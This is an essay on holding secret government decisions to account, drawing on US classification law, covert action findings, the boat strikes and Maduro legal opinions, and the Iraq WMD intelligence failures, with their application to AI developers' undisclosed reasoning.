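# Holding decisions to account when their reasons are secret: national security practice and its use for AI developers

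## What it takes to hold a secret reason to account

Governments keep some information secret because releasing it could help an enemy or expose a source, but they also use it to make decisions and defend them. A president may say that intelligence shows that a foreign country is hiding weapons, as George W. Bush did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or a minister may deport someone as a danger to the country on evidence that the person never sees. People who hear such a justification must accept or reject it without seeing the evidence. Democracies have therefore built procedures that let others examine it: written records of the reasons, committees that meet behind closed doors, inspectors, judges who read papers in private, and release of the papers years later. The same problem arises when frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, defend a decision by citing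 capabilities or competitors' plans that they will not disclose.

### Explanation, questions, judgment and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, gives the standard narrow definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a minister or an agency, must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is more useful here than the broad use of the word, which covers almost anything good in public life; one scholar counts courteous service as part of accountability.

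Those consequences range from fines and prosecution to a ruined career, and Bovens requires only that they be possible. An official who could lose nothing by giving a bad answer is just supplying information. The forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, usually reports what it found, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Openness alone does not meet the definition, because an agency can publish a document that nobody has the job of examining. Openness is also not necessary, which matters a good deal for secret decisions. A committee that meets in private can be a forum if it can question, judge and bring about consequences.

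Suppose a minister announces that secret intelligence justified an air strike. The minister can still give a partial explanation ("we had reliable information about an imminent attack"), but questioning is much less effective. If a reporter asks how many sources there were and the minister declines to answer, the reporter cannot tell whether the refusal protects the source or the minister. Any judgment of the decision then has to rest on the minister's reputation. Most of the consequences also disappear, because voters cannot punish an error they cannot detect. They may still punish a visible disaster, but that is a much cruder check. Secrecy can also cut the link between the body that finds fault and the body that punishes, since an inspector who discovers a mistake in a classified file may have no lawful way to tell the people who could act on it.

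### Who classifies, and who may look

In the United States the rules on classified information come almost entirely from the president. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) names nuclear weapons information, which a 1954 statute governs, as the main exception. Executive Order 13526 (published on govinfo) gives certain officials "original classification authority", which lets them classify information that the government owns or controls if it falls into one of the order's categories and its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must not classify in cases of significant doubt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526* (2010) sets out three levels: Confidential, Secret for "serious damage"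 and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". To read the material, according to The IT Law Wiki, a person generally has to show eligibility to the head of the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information, so a clearance alone is not enough.

These rules constrain officials less than they appear to. Steven Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, points out that the order defines "damage" as harm, and "national security" as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. Officials must be *able* to describe the damage they expect, but they need not do so. President Nixon's 1972 order had at least listed examples for the top classification level, including armed hostilities against the United States. Under the looser wording, officials reach odd results. A 2004 Senate committee report withheld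 the price that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for an aluminum tube, then printed the figure, $17.50, nine pages later.

The intelligence budget total is a more serious case. The director of central intelligence released it in 1997, under pressure from a lawsuit by Aftergood, and again in 1998. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 figures, this time including the amount the administration had requested, the director, George Tenet, declared under oath that disclosure would damage national security. He argued that a rise or a cut would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own agencies. The court accepted this, and the government published no further total until 2007. Tenet's argument had some merit, but the person best placed to say whether the earlier releases had done any harm was also the person who wanted to stop them, and the court had little other evidence.

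The executive branch collects the intelligence, decides what is secret and who may read it, and then makes the public case for acting on it. An official who wants to persuade the public can release a report that helps the case and keep an awkward one secret, a practice known as selective disclosure. Anyone else who publishes the awkward report risks prosecution. Very few people can end up controlling what is released. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the president's statement that one of his appointees, Bill Pulte, was free to choose what to declassify.

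### The case for keeping the secret

There are still real reasons for secrecy. A former official, whom DiMolfetta quoted on the Pulte announcement, warned that careless release could expose methods of breaking into foreign computers, damage relations with other governments and lead to deaths. Aftergood, a long-standing critic of the system, accepts that secrecy clearly serves security when it protects a confidential source's identity, a current military operation or the design of an advanced weapon. Methods also need protection, because people who learn that someone is reading their messages change how they send them. Negotiators need some privacy too, so that each side can suggest concessions without immediately having to defend them at home.

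Officials also have a reason to withhold small, harmless-looking details, because intelligence services can piece them together into a picture of the whole, as David Pozen (2010) describes in *Deep Secrecy*. Pozen criticises this argument for having no natural stopping point, since it gives officials a reason to withhold nearly anything.

Pozen weighs these benefits against the harm secrecy does to the decisions themselves. People who deliberate in a closed circle hear less dissent, overlook facts that outsiders know and reinforce their existing biases, even when all of them are honest. Dorota Mokrosinska raises a different objection in *Necessary but Illegitimate*. She accepts that executive secrecy is needed but argues that this need does not make it legitimate in a democracy. If she is right, an official who has shown that a secret protects the country still owes the public something more,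 though political theorists disagree about what.

### Thompson, Pozen and Sagar on secrecy in a democracy

Much of the argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this test applies to the principle (Kant's "maxim"), not to the particular act, so it allows some secrecy. For example, a government can announce that it conceals the names of its informants without announcing the names.

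Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, turned this into a demand on institutions. Thompson argued that officials cannot ask the public to approve a particular secret, because asking would reveal it, and compared the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But officials can publicly defend the decision to keep secrets of that kind, along with the rules for keeping them. Thompson calls this second-order publicity, which lets the public debate the choice to keep secrets without learning their contents. The published executive order on classification is an example. Pozen uses the same idea to make a democratic case for secrecy. Officials are carrying out a mandate if voters have authorized them to keep certain kinds of secrets and they stay faithful to that authority and submit to review afterwards.

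The weakness is that people can't always tell from a general rule what is being kept secret under it. Americans who know the classification rules expect the government to hide the identities of its undercover agents. The same public rule also covered radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War, and hardly anyone at the time would have guessed this from knowing that the government was entitled to military secrecy. Pozen takes the example of the experiments from earlier work by Thompson and Amy Gutmann.

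Pozen addresses this gap by distinguishing shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody outside the group can learn about it, check it or influence its use. For example, photographs of abused detainees are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is holding them back. A newspaper can then demand them, or a court can order their release. Neither would happen if nobody outside the group knew the photographs existed.

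Most secrets fall somewhere in between, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Who knows can matter more than how many. If the CIA plans to assassinate a foreign leader, telling another dozen of its own officers changes little, while telling a few Justice Department lawyers might stop the plot, because their job is to enforce the law. Timing matters because outsiders who learn of the plan the day after the killing can no longer affect it.

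Pozen acknowledges that deep secrecy sometimes does good. A public health agency might prevent a panic by keeping quiet about a new virus until it knows whether the virus is dangerous. But the agency would then be deciding alone how to weigh panic against people's chance to protect themselves. It has no special expertise on that question, and it would not have to give anyone a reason.

An official who publicly cites secret intelligence turns it into a shallow secret. This is the more hopeful of Pozen's two cases, since people at least know what to ask for. But the announcement covers only the evidence supporting the official's claim. A dissenting report in the same file, or a note that the main source has lied before, can remain a deep secret even when the claim is public. A forum that sees only the evidence the official cited will miss it.

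Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), is pessimistic about whether any forum can do better. He argues that judges and legislators lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm a disclosure would do, so they defer to the executive they are meant to check. Jason Manosevitz's review of the book in the CIA's journal, also titled *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), goes through the argument institution by institution. Courts often side with the executive when it wants to withhold evidence. Congress relies on the executive for information, and the few members briefed on secret programs cannot lawfully reveal them or investigate them in public unless the programs become public some other way. Leakers and the press do expose secrets, often prompting Congress and the courts to act, but they are neither elected nor appointed by elected representatives.

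Sagar still ends up accepting some leaks, under conditions that Aftergood lists in another review of the book. The leak should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and be as limited in scope as possible. Leakers should also identify themselves, unless the wrongdoing is gross. Sagar calls this "bitter medicine", because the public can never be sure which leaks to believe.

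Aftergood (2014) thinks Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* gives up on official checks too early. Sagar doubted that internal reviewers would have any incentive to favor openness. Aftergood points out that between 1996 and 2012, an executive-branch panel that hears appeals against classification decisions overturned the agency completely in 27% of its cases and partly in another 41%. These figures weaken Sagar's claim, but they cover only decisions that someone appealed, and they concern whether a document should stay secret. They don't show whether the same officials would challenge a president's reasons for a planned operation.

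Ross Bellaby (2019), in *Too Many Secrets?*, also worries that politicians whom the executive lets into the secret are then out of sight of the public they are supposed to represent. Bellaby would give the job of scrutiny to an independent body of experts and representatives of society, and would make the intelligence agencies argue for keeping information secret instead of making outsiders argue for its release.

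Sagar is right that every overseer of secret decisions depends on the executive, but some depend on it much more than others. A judge who reads one sworn statement from an agency relies on that agency almost completely, while an inspector with the right to open any file and question any employee can find a dissenting report that nobody mentioned.

### What checking adds: a worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that difference should matter to people who will never see the file. Suppose an official announces that secret intelligence has revealed a plot. Before the announcement, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that such a plot exists. Officials announce a real plot 95% of the time. When there is no plot, they still announce one 60% of the time, perhaps because they misread thin evidence or because the announcement suits them. How likely should the listener now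 think it is that the plot exists?

Imagine 1,000 situations of this kind. In 300 of them the plot is real, and officials announce 285 of those plots (95% of 300). In the other 700 there is no plot, but in 420 of those cases (60% of 700) officials announce one anyway. The listener hears 705 announcements, of which 285, or about 40%, are true. A solemn statement from a high official has therefore raised the listener's estimate of the probability that the plot is real only from 30% to 40%.

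A cleared reviewer is someone outside the decision who may read the secret material and can stop claims that it does not support. If adding one cuts the share of imaginary plots that officials announce from 60% to 10%, they still announce the 285 real plots but only 70 imaginary ones. About 80% of the 355 announcements are then true. The listener has seen no more evidence than before, and the official may have used exactly the same words.

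The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

belief after the claim = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *f*)

Here *f* is the share of cases without a plot in which officials announce one anyway. If *f* is 0.60, the listener's estimate that there is a plot becomes 0.285/0.705, or 40%. If *f* is 0.10, it becomes 0.285/0.355, or 80%. If officials announced a plot 95% of the time whether or not there was one, the estimate would remain unchanged at 30%.

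Real reviewers also sometimes demand too much proof. If this one demanded so much that officials announced only 70% of real plots, the listener would hear 210 true claims and 70 false ones. The listener's belief would still rise to 75%, but another 75 real plots would go unannounced. A government that objects to review because it causes delay or caution is worried about this kind of loss.

The listener also has to know that the review is real. Someone who thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be thorough or to approve everything should put *f* halfway between the two figures, at 35%, and give the claim a probability of about 54%. Even if the reviewer is good, someone who has never heard of them stays at a probability of 40%.

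## Recording the reason before acting: covert action findings

Anyone who reviews a secret decision needs a statement of why officials made it. If officials write the statement afterwards, they already know how things turned out and can pick the reason that looks best. They can't do this in a contemporaneous record, which they write when they make the decision.

American law requires the president to record the reason for a covert action before it begins, by signing a written determination called a finding. Covert action is government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code, and Congress wrote most of them in response to something a president or his staff had done.

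### Deniability, and the Iran arms sales

No such law existed in the CIA's first decades. When Dwight Eisenhower authorized the agency to overthrow Iran's elected government in 1953, he had no statutory duty to tell Congress, and Congress had no framework for overseeing intelligence (DeVine 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). Officials avoided putting a president's approval on paper so that he could plausibly deny knowing about an operation if it came to light. This hid the facts from American investigators as well as from foreign governments. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church examined CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders, and could not establish whether the presidents of the time had approved them.

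By then Congress had passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974, which barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action unless the president had found it important to national security. A president who had made a finding could no longer deny knowing about the action. But he did not have to put the finding in writing, and the amendment covered only the CIA.

Both gaps mattered in the 1980s. In November 1985 the CIA helped move American-made Hawk anti-aircraft missiles from Israel to Iran in an effort to free American hostages in Lebanon. President Reagan had not signed a finding. When the CIA's deputy director learned of the flight, he insisted on one, and the agency's general counsel drafted a text approving what officials had already done. Reagan signed it in early December. The text presented the deal as arms for hostages. A year later, as the affair was becoming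 public, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, tore up the signed copy. He told Congress that it would have embarrassed the president politically.

In January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, this time for direct arms sales to Iran. He signed it before the shipments it covered, and it gave broader aims, including better relations with a more moderate government in Tehran. But in it he also instructed the CIA director not to tell Congress, and the intelligence committees learned of it only after a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales that November. Officials had therefore recorded their reasons in time, but for ten months nobody outside the executive branch could question them.

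### Section 3093, clause by clause

Congress rewrote the law in 1991 and has amended it several times since, most heavily in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine personally that a covert action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. Presidents can therefore no longer claim, as they once could, that they didn't know about an action.

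The determination must be in writing. In an emergency the president may act first, but someone must record the decision in writing at the time, and the president must turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. This rule addresses the argument by Reagan's lawyers that he had approved the early Iran shipments orally.

Apart from that emergency procedure, a finding may not authorize anything that has already happened. Under this rule, the December 1985 document could not have authorized the November missile shipment.

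The finding must specify every department, agency or other government entity that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. Staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, had carried out much of the Iran operation. They also organized secret supplies for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and some officials argued that limits on the CIA did not apply to the council's staff. A covert operation now needs a finding whichever government office runs it.

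The president must also specify whether outsiders will take part, such as a foreign government or a private arms dealer. The Iran sales had used both. However, the president does not have to identify the outsiders.

A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes that the Reagan administration broke the Boland Amendments, which restricted military aid to the Contras, by using money from the Iran arms sales to buy the Contras supplies. The prohibition does not mention international law, and the Research Service lists a possible breach of international law as a separate question for legislators to raise.

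A companion section, 3094, bars agencies from spending any money on a covert action until the finding exists. It covers funds "otherwise available" as well as money that Congress appropriated. The 1974 amendment covered only appropriated money, so it did not apply to the profits from selling missiles to Iran.

The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the report may instead go to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Jimmy Carter had told Congress nothing before the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, and Reagan told it nothing for most of 1986. Congress still did not say how many days "timely" allows, so a determined president could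 probably repeat some of Reagan's delay. Destroying the record would be harder because the chair of each committee now receives a signed copy.

Covert actions also grow. The Iran operation began as a way to free hostages and ended up paying for a war in Central America. The president must therefore notify Congress in writing of any significant change to an approved action, or any significant new undertaking under an old finding. In 2010 Congress listed what the president has to consider in deciding what is significant:

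- a significant risk of loss of life
- an expansion of existing authorities
- significant spending
- a risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaks.

The 2010 amendments also require agencies to give the committees the legal basis for a covert action on request, and require the White House to keep a list of the members it told and the date it told each one. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) cites observers who say that briefings in earlier decades were oral and often cursory. A legislator and an official could then disagree for years about what the official had told the legislator.

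### Military operations that need no finding

These rules apply only to covert action, whose legal definition excludes "traditional military activities". Lawyers call the boundary the line between Title 50 and Title 10, the parts of the US Code that govern intelligence and the armed forces. When Congress passed the 1991 Act, its negotiators explained that an activity must meet three conditions to fall under the exception. A US military commander must direct and control it, it must relate to hostilities that are under way or for which officials have approved planning, and the US role in the overall operation must be apparent or the government must intend to acknowledge it.

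A mission can still be completely secret if it supports a larger operation the government admits to. DeVine observes that such missions carry many of the same dangers as covert action, including deaths and exposure of the US role. Yet the Defense Department generally tells the armed services committees about them after they have started, often as part of a briefing on the larger campaign. Members of Congress have complained that the military applies its terms too broadly to avoid oversight by the intelligence committees. One such term is "operational preparation of the environment", which can cover reconnaissance, building infrastructure and clandestine intelligence collection in a place where troops may later fight.

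An action is also covert only if the government means to hide *its role*. If the president orders an attack and announces it the same day, the attack is not covert action and he needs no finding, even if he keeps the evidence and the legal reasoning secret.

### The drug boats

In early 2025 White House officials proposed that the CIA carry out lethal strikes on drug traffickers, and work began on a draft finding. This account comes from *White House blew past legal concerns in deadly strikes on drug boats*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald based on interviews with almost 20 people, many of them anonymous. Skeptical lawyers at the CIA and elsewhere asked whether the government could defend killing civilian traffickers if the cartels were not trying to attack Americans, and whether it could lawfully kill people without knowing who they were. Stephen Miller, one of the president's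 closest advisers, and his team also wanted to publicize the strikes, including with videos, although covert action is supposed to conceal the government's role. After the lawyers objected in late spring, the administration chose an alternative already under discussion and assigned the strikes to the military.

The drafting had at least brought out objections while there was time to act on them. Lawyers from the CIA, the Justice, State and Defense departments and the office of the director of national intelligence typically review a proposed finding, so its supporters have to defend it to people who did not propose it. The statute does not require this review, and a president can weaken it by changing the reviewers. By summer the National Security Council's full-time legal staff of about six was gone. In late September the CIA's director made his deputy, Michael Ellis, acting general counsel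 in place of a career lawyer who had questioned the agency's use of lethal force. Ellis supported a new finding, which President Trump signed in October.

The administration disputes that lawyers were pushed aside. A senior official told the Post that a group of four career lawyers and four political appointees had unanimously judged that the president could legally order the strikes. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised concerns with attorneys in the chain of command. A former official dismissed the worries inside the CIA as "hand-wringing" by people who did not want the mission. Reading the signed finding might not settle any of this, because the president does not have to mention objections in it.

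Trump then took the very unusual step of publicly acknowledging that he had authorized CIA covert action in Venezuela. In Pozen's terms, the finding became a shallow secret, because people knew it existed and could demand to see it, though they still knew very little about what it allowed. In the BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action*, Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer, said that the finding sets the limits of the operation and that in practice there are hardly any. People familiar with the October finding told the Post that it was broad and covered lethal force against transnational criminal organizations. A broader aim makes the record less useful, because almost anything the CIA does later will fit it.

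For the boats there was a different set of documents. Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, set out their dates while deciding a lawsuit in New York over access to the government's legal reasoning:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Trump directs the Defense Department to use force against criminal groups that the government has designated as terrorist organizations |
| August 5 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues the order to strike suspected drug vessels |
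| September 2 | The military carries out the first strike |
| September 5 | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues its written opinion on the legal authority for the strikes |

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives legal advice that the executive branch treats as binding. The U.S. government (2026) told the court that the OLC opinion "memorializes" advice given to help the president decide whether to act. That may well be true, but the document is dated three days after the first deaths, and an outsider cannot tell whether the earlier advice had the same reasoning, facts or doubts. Even the emergency rule for findings would have required a written record when the president decided and a finished document within 48 hours. Trump gave his directive on July 25, so that deadline would have passed weeks before the first strike.

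In October 2025 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, complained in a letter that they had received "virtually no information" about the spy agencies' part in the boat strikes. The Daily Herald's *Top Democrats demand details of spy agencies’ role in boat strikes* reports that they said they had not been told which agencies were helping, with how many people, or whether anyone was checking afterwards what drugs the boats had carried. Himes and Warner called this a clear violation of the duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". That duty also covers intelligence activities other than covert action, but the 2023 Congressional Research Service report explains that each agency decides for itself which of those activities it has to report.

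The White House had not yet shared the OLC opinion either. It let members of Congress and their staffs read the opinion in mid-November, according to *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, a page by the ACLU, one of the groups suing for the opinion's release. After reading it, one senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything." By June 21, 2026, Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* had counted 66 strikes and 215 people killed, and the public still could not read the opinion.

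### Secret law with a reading list

A secret legal opinion can protect officials as well as explain a decision. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*, a legal commentary, argues that an OLC opinion effectively guarantees officials who rely on it that no later administration will prosecute them. Some junior officers asked military lawyers for written sign-off of their own before taking part in the strikes, but they do not appear to have received it.

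On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "working law", the rules it was applying to the strikes. An agency cannot keep such rules secret just by calling them internal deliberation or a lawyer's advice. The government could still withhold the opinion as advice to the president, but only if it had stayed within the president's close circle. The U.S. government (2026) had told the court that there were four physical copies of the opinion, all under strict control. Engelmayer ordered officials to tell him, privately and under oath, who had seen it, when and why. They objected that this intruded on the executive's powers, and on October 27 he called their arguments baseless and refused to withdraw the order.

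The list of people who read the opinion is useful evidence of how it was used, whether or not the opinion itself is released. If only the president's advisers saw it, it was probably meant to inform his decision. If operational commanders also had it, they may have been using it as a rulebook.

### The opinion on capturing Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to the United States for trial. Republican leaders said they had received no advance notice. Ten days after the raid, the Justice Department released a heavily redacted OLC opinion on it (Pompilio 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). The opinion is dated December 23, so the lawyers had written down their reasoning before the raid.

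The lawyers had worked fast, from facts that other officials "briefed to us on December 22, 2025" (Bertrand and Cohen, *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law*). The central legal question was whether the raid would amount to a war that needed approval from Congress. AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that the lawyers thought it would not, partly because, they wrote, "we were assured" that there was no contingency plan for a substantial and sustained operation. They were similarly assured that there was no plan to occupy the country if Maduro's removal led to unrest. They also wrote that they "were told to assume" that as many as 200 armed guards protected Maduro, which supported using soldiers for what the administration called law enforcement.

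Lawyers who advise on a future operation have to take some facts from others, and it is good practice to say which. The lawyers advising on the Maduro operation were also frank about weak evidence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a hostile but close reading of their opinion, collects the admissions. The lawyers described intelligence on Maduro's ties to the supposed armed conflict with drug groups as "somewhat contradictory", and said the intelligence agencies had struggled to corroborate reports that he personally directed drug trafficking. To support the claim that he could be called the de facto leader of a cartel, the opinion cites two Drug Enforcement Administration reports, but neither lists him among the cartel's important members, and one names somebody else as the leader.

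So a reader learns far more about the evidence from this opinion than from a finding that fully complies with the statute. The opinion is weaker on responsibility for the facts, because nobody in the published text vouches for the number of guards or the absence of a plan to stay. The lawyers relied on officials who briefed them, and concluded only that the president "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the raid. The president could then rely on the lawyers. In a finding, by contrast, the president has to make the determination and sign it.

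The White House also chooses what to ask OLC. Before the release, Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* warned that OLC answers only the questions it is asked, using the facts it is given. Officials could ask about arresting an indicted man and leave out any plans for Venezuela's oil. A careful and honest opinion can therefore cover a narrower operation than the president intends.

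The release also showed the public part of the reasoning in another secret opinion, the one on the boat strikes. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* points out that the lawyers, while discussing those strikes in the Maduro opinion, mentioned that the law of war permits killing civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities".

### What a finding can prove

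A finding is good evidence of who decided, when and for what stated aim. Because the president signs it, he cannot easily blame subordinates for what it authorizes. An investigator can use a dated finding to show that an operation began before the president approved it, that an agency took part without authority, or that officials later gave the public a different aim.

A signed finding is poor evidence that the decision was sound. Suppose two presidents sign identical findings, each stating that covert action against a foreign gang is necessary and important to national security. One has intercepted orders for an attack on an American city, and the other has only the word of one paid informant. Both findings satisfy the statute. The finding Reagan signed in January 1986 was close to the second case. The hope of dealing with moderates in Tehran depended heavily on an Iranian middleman, Manucher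 Ghorbanifar, who had failed a CIA lie-detector test days before Reagan signed.

A sincere aim can also be badly matched to the action. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* points out that little of the cocaine and virtually none of the fentanyl entering the United States passes through Venezuela. A finding aimed at reducing the drug supply could be valid without addressing that objection. The 2018 Congressional Research Service report suggests that committees ask about the premises behind the operation, any precedent for it, its plausible long-term effects and the likely result of doing nothing. Officials could answer these questions in the record before anyone asks.

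### The fields of a useful record

Officials who expect investigators to read a fuller record may write defensively or keep the real discussion oral, and a leak of that record would do more damage. Both problems are smaller if the record is short and cites secret reports by file number instead of copying them. The fields below would suit most decisions that rest on secret evidence, including those made by AI developers. They combine what section 3093 already requires with what was missing in these cases.

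| Field | What the decision-maker writes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and signature | The exact action, and the name of the person who ordered it | Presidents before 1974 could deny knowledge |
| Time | When the person decided, including any oral approval, and when someone wrote it down | The boat-strike opinion came three days after the first strike |
| Aim | A result specific enough that a reader could later say it had failed | Almost any operation fits a broad finding |
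| Participants | Every agency and outside party, by name | Section 3093 asks only whether third parties will take part |
| Evidence | The main reports, how reliable their sources are and how confident the analysts were | A bare determination reads the same whether the evidence is strong or weak |
| Contrary evidence and dissent | What points the other way, who objected and what answer they got | Nothing obliges a president to mention the lawyers' doubts |
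| Assumptions | Each fact taken on trust, and the name of the official who vouched for it | OLC "was assured" about Venezuela by people the published text does not identify |
| Legal basis | The question the lawyers answered, and the facts on which the answer depends | A narrow question can produce a favorable opinion |
| Alternatives | The other options, including doing nothing, and why the decision-maker rejected them | A reader cannot judge necessity without them |
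| Limits | An end date, and the changes that would require a new decision | The Iran arms sales came to fund the Contras |
| Copies and readers | Where the copies are, who has read them and when, with one copy outside the decision-maker's control | Poindexter could tear up the December 1985 finding |

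## Testing secret evidence before a decision rests on it

A president who writes down the evidence for a secret decision usually got it from the intelligence agencies and had little time to check it. Somebody else has to check it, preferably before anyone acts. In October 2002 the US agencies told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. American troops invaded five months later and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear weapons program. Official inquiries then went through the secret files, so outsiders now know a great deal about how analysts reached these judgments.

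### From raw report to national estimate

An intelligence judgment starts with raw reports, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or a note of what an informant said. Analysts in several agencies read them and write assessments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the managers who approve an assessment often do not read the reports behind it, and that they tend to edit a senior analyst's prose without examining the substance. If no other agency reviews the text, one analyst's view can reach the president before anyone who knows the subject equally well has checked it.

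A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment, is supposed to go through more hands:

1. A policymaker, legislator or military commander asks for it, and officials list the questions it must answer.
2. A national intelligence officer, a senior specialist who works for all the agencies jointly, manages the drafting.
3. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and meet to argue over it. An agency that fails to persuade the others can add a written dissent.
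4. Other analysts and a panel of outside experts read the draft.
5. The heads of the agencies approve it. In 2002 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, chaired that meeting, and the estimate was formally his.

Readers of an estimate need to know both how likely something is and how good the evidence is. In December 2001, for example, analysts put the chance that Iraq's weapons program included smallpox at 40–60% and, on the same chart, rated the quality of their information "poor". The key judgments at the front of the October 2002 estimate said only that the chances were "even". The warning that credible evidence was limited appeared deep in the text, because the officials in charge wanted to save space. Someone who read only the summary could not tell whether analysts had weighed strong evidence on both sides or had hardly any evidence.

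### Three weeks in September 2002

In September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorize war, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject. National intelligence officers told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they would ideally have about three months for an estimate, but this one took about three weeks. The officer in charge had his instructions by September 12, circulated a draft on September 23 and held a single all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts two days later. The agency heads approved the text on October 1.

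To save time, the drafters pasted together language from existing papers and skipped both the peer review and the outside panel. The vice chairman of the council that manages estimates thought outsiders would have added only "an amen chorus", because none of them held a different view. Yet two agencies had been disputing the CIA's main nuclear evidence for more than a year.

The committee concluded that more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies. Most of the analysts agreed that their conclusions would have stayed the same, but several regretted the wording. The key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, and CIA analysts said afterwards that the sentence should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge". Omitting those words was more serious than the committee allowed, because they tell readers that the sentence is an inference.

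### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy aluminum tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them, made of a very strong alloy and each 81 millimeters across and 900 millimeters long. Tubes like these can be made into rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. They can also be used as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

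The CIA wrote on April 10, 2001, that the tubes had little use except in enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day, and within a month it had matched the tubes to Iraq's 81-millimeter rocket. Iraq had declared tubes of the same alloy and dimensions for that rocket, and international inspectors had found more than 66,000 of them in 1996. The tubes would also have made poor centrifuge rotors, because their walls were more than three times as thick as those in the 1950s design that the CIA said they matched.

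The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than a rocket seemed to require. Pentagon rocket engineers had an innocent explanation, which was that inexperienced designers ask for more precision than they need as a precaution. In early 2003 the inspectors confirmed something close to this in Iraq by following the paperwork for each tightening of the specification through the ministry and matching it to a purchase request.

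The CIA tested its theory in ways that were unlikely to refute it. It ran laboratory tests on the tubes without inviting the Energy Department, and one of its analysts told the committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". It also gave outside contractors a stack of its own documents on September 16, 2002, and received a paper supporting its view the next day.

Four of the agencies involved analyze intelligence from every kind of source. Two of them, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the other two, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought they were for rockets. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department accepted that judgment because of other evidence, such as Iraq's interest in making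 magnets.

The key judgments said that "most agencies" found the tubes and other purchases compelling, and noted the Energy Department's disagreement in parentheses. They did not mention that this department had the centrifuge experts. Tenet told the committee that he had not known about the dispute until the drafting began, so until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

### Tanker trucks and Curveball

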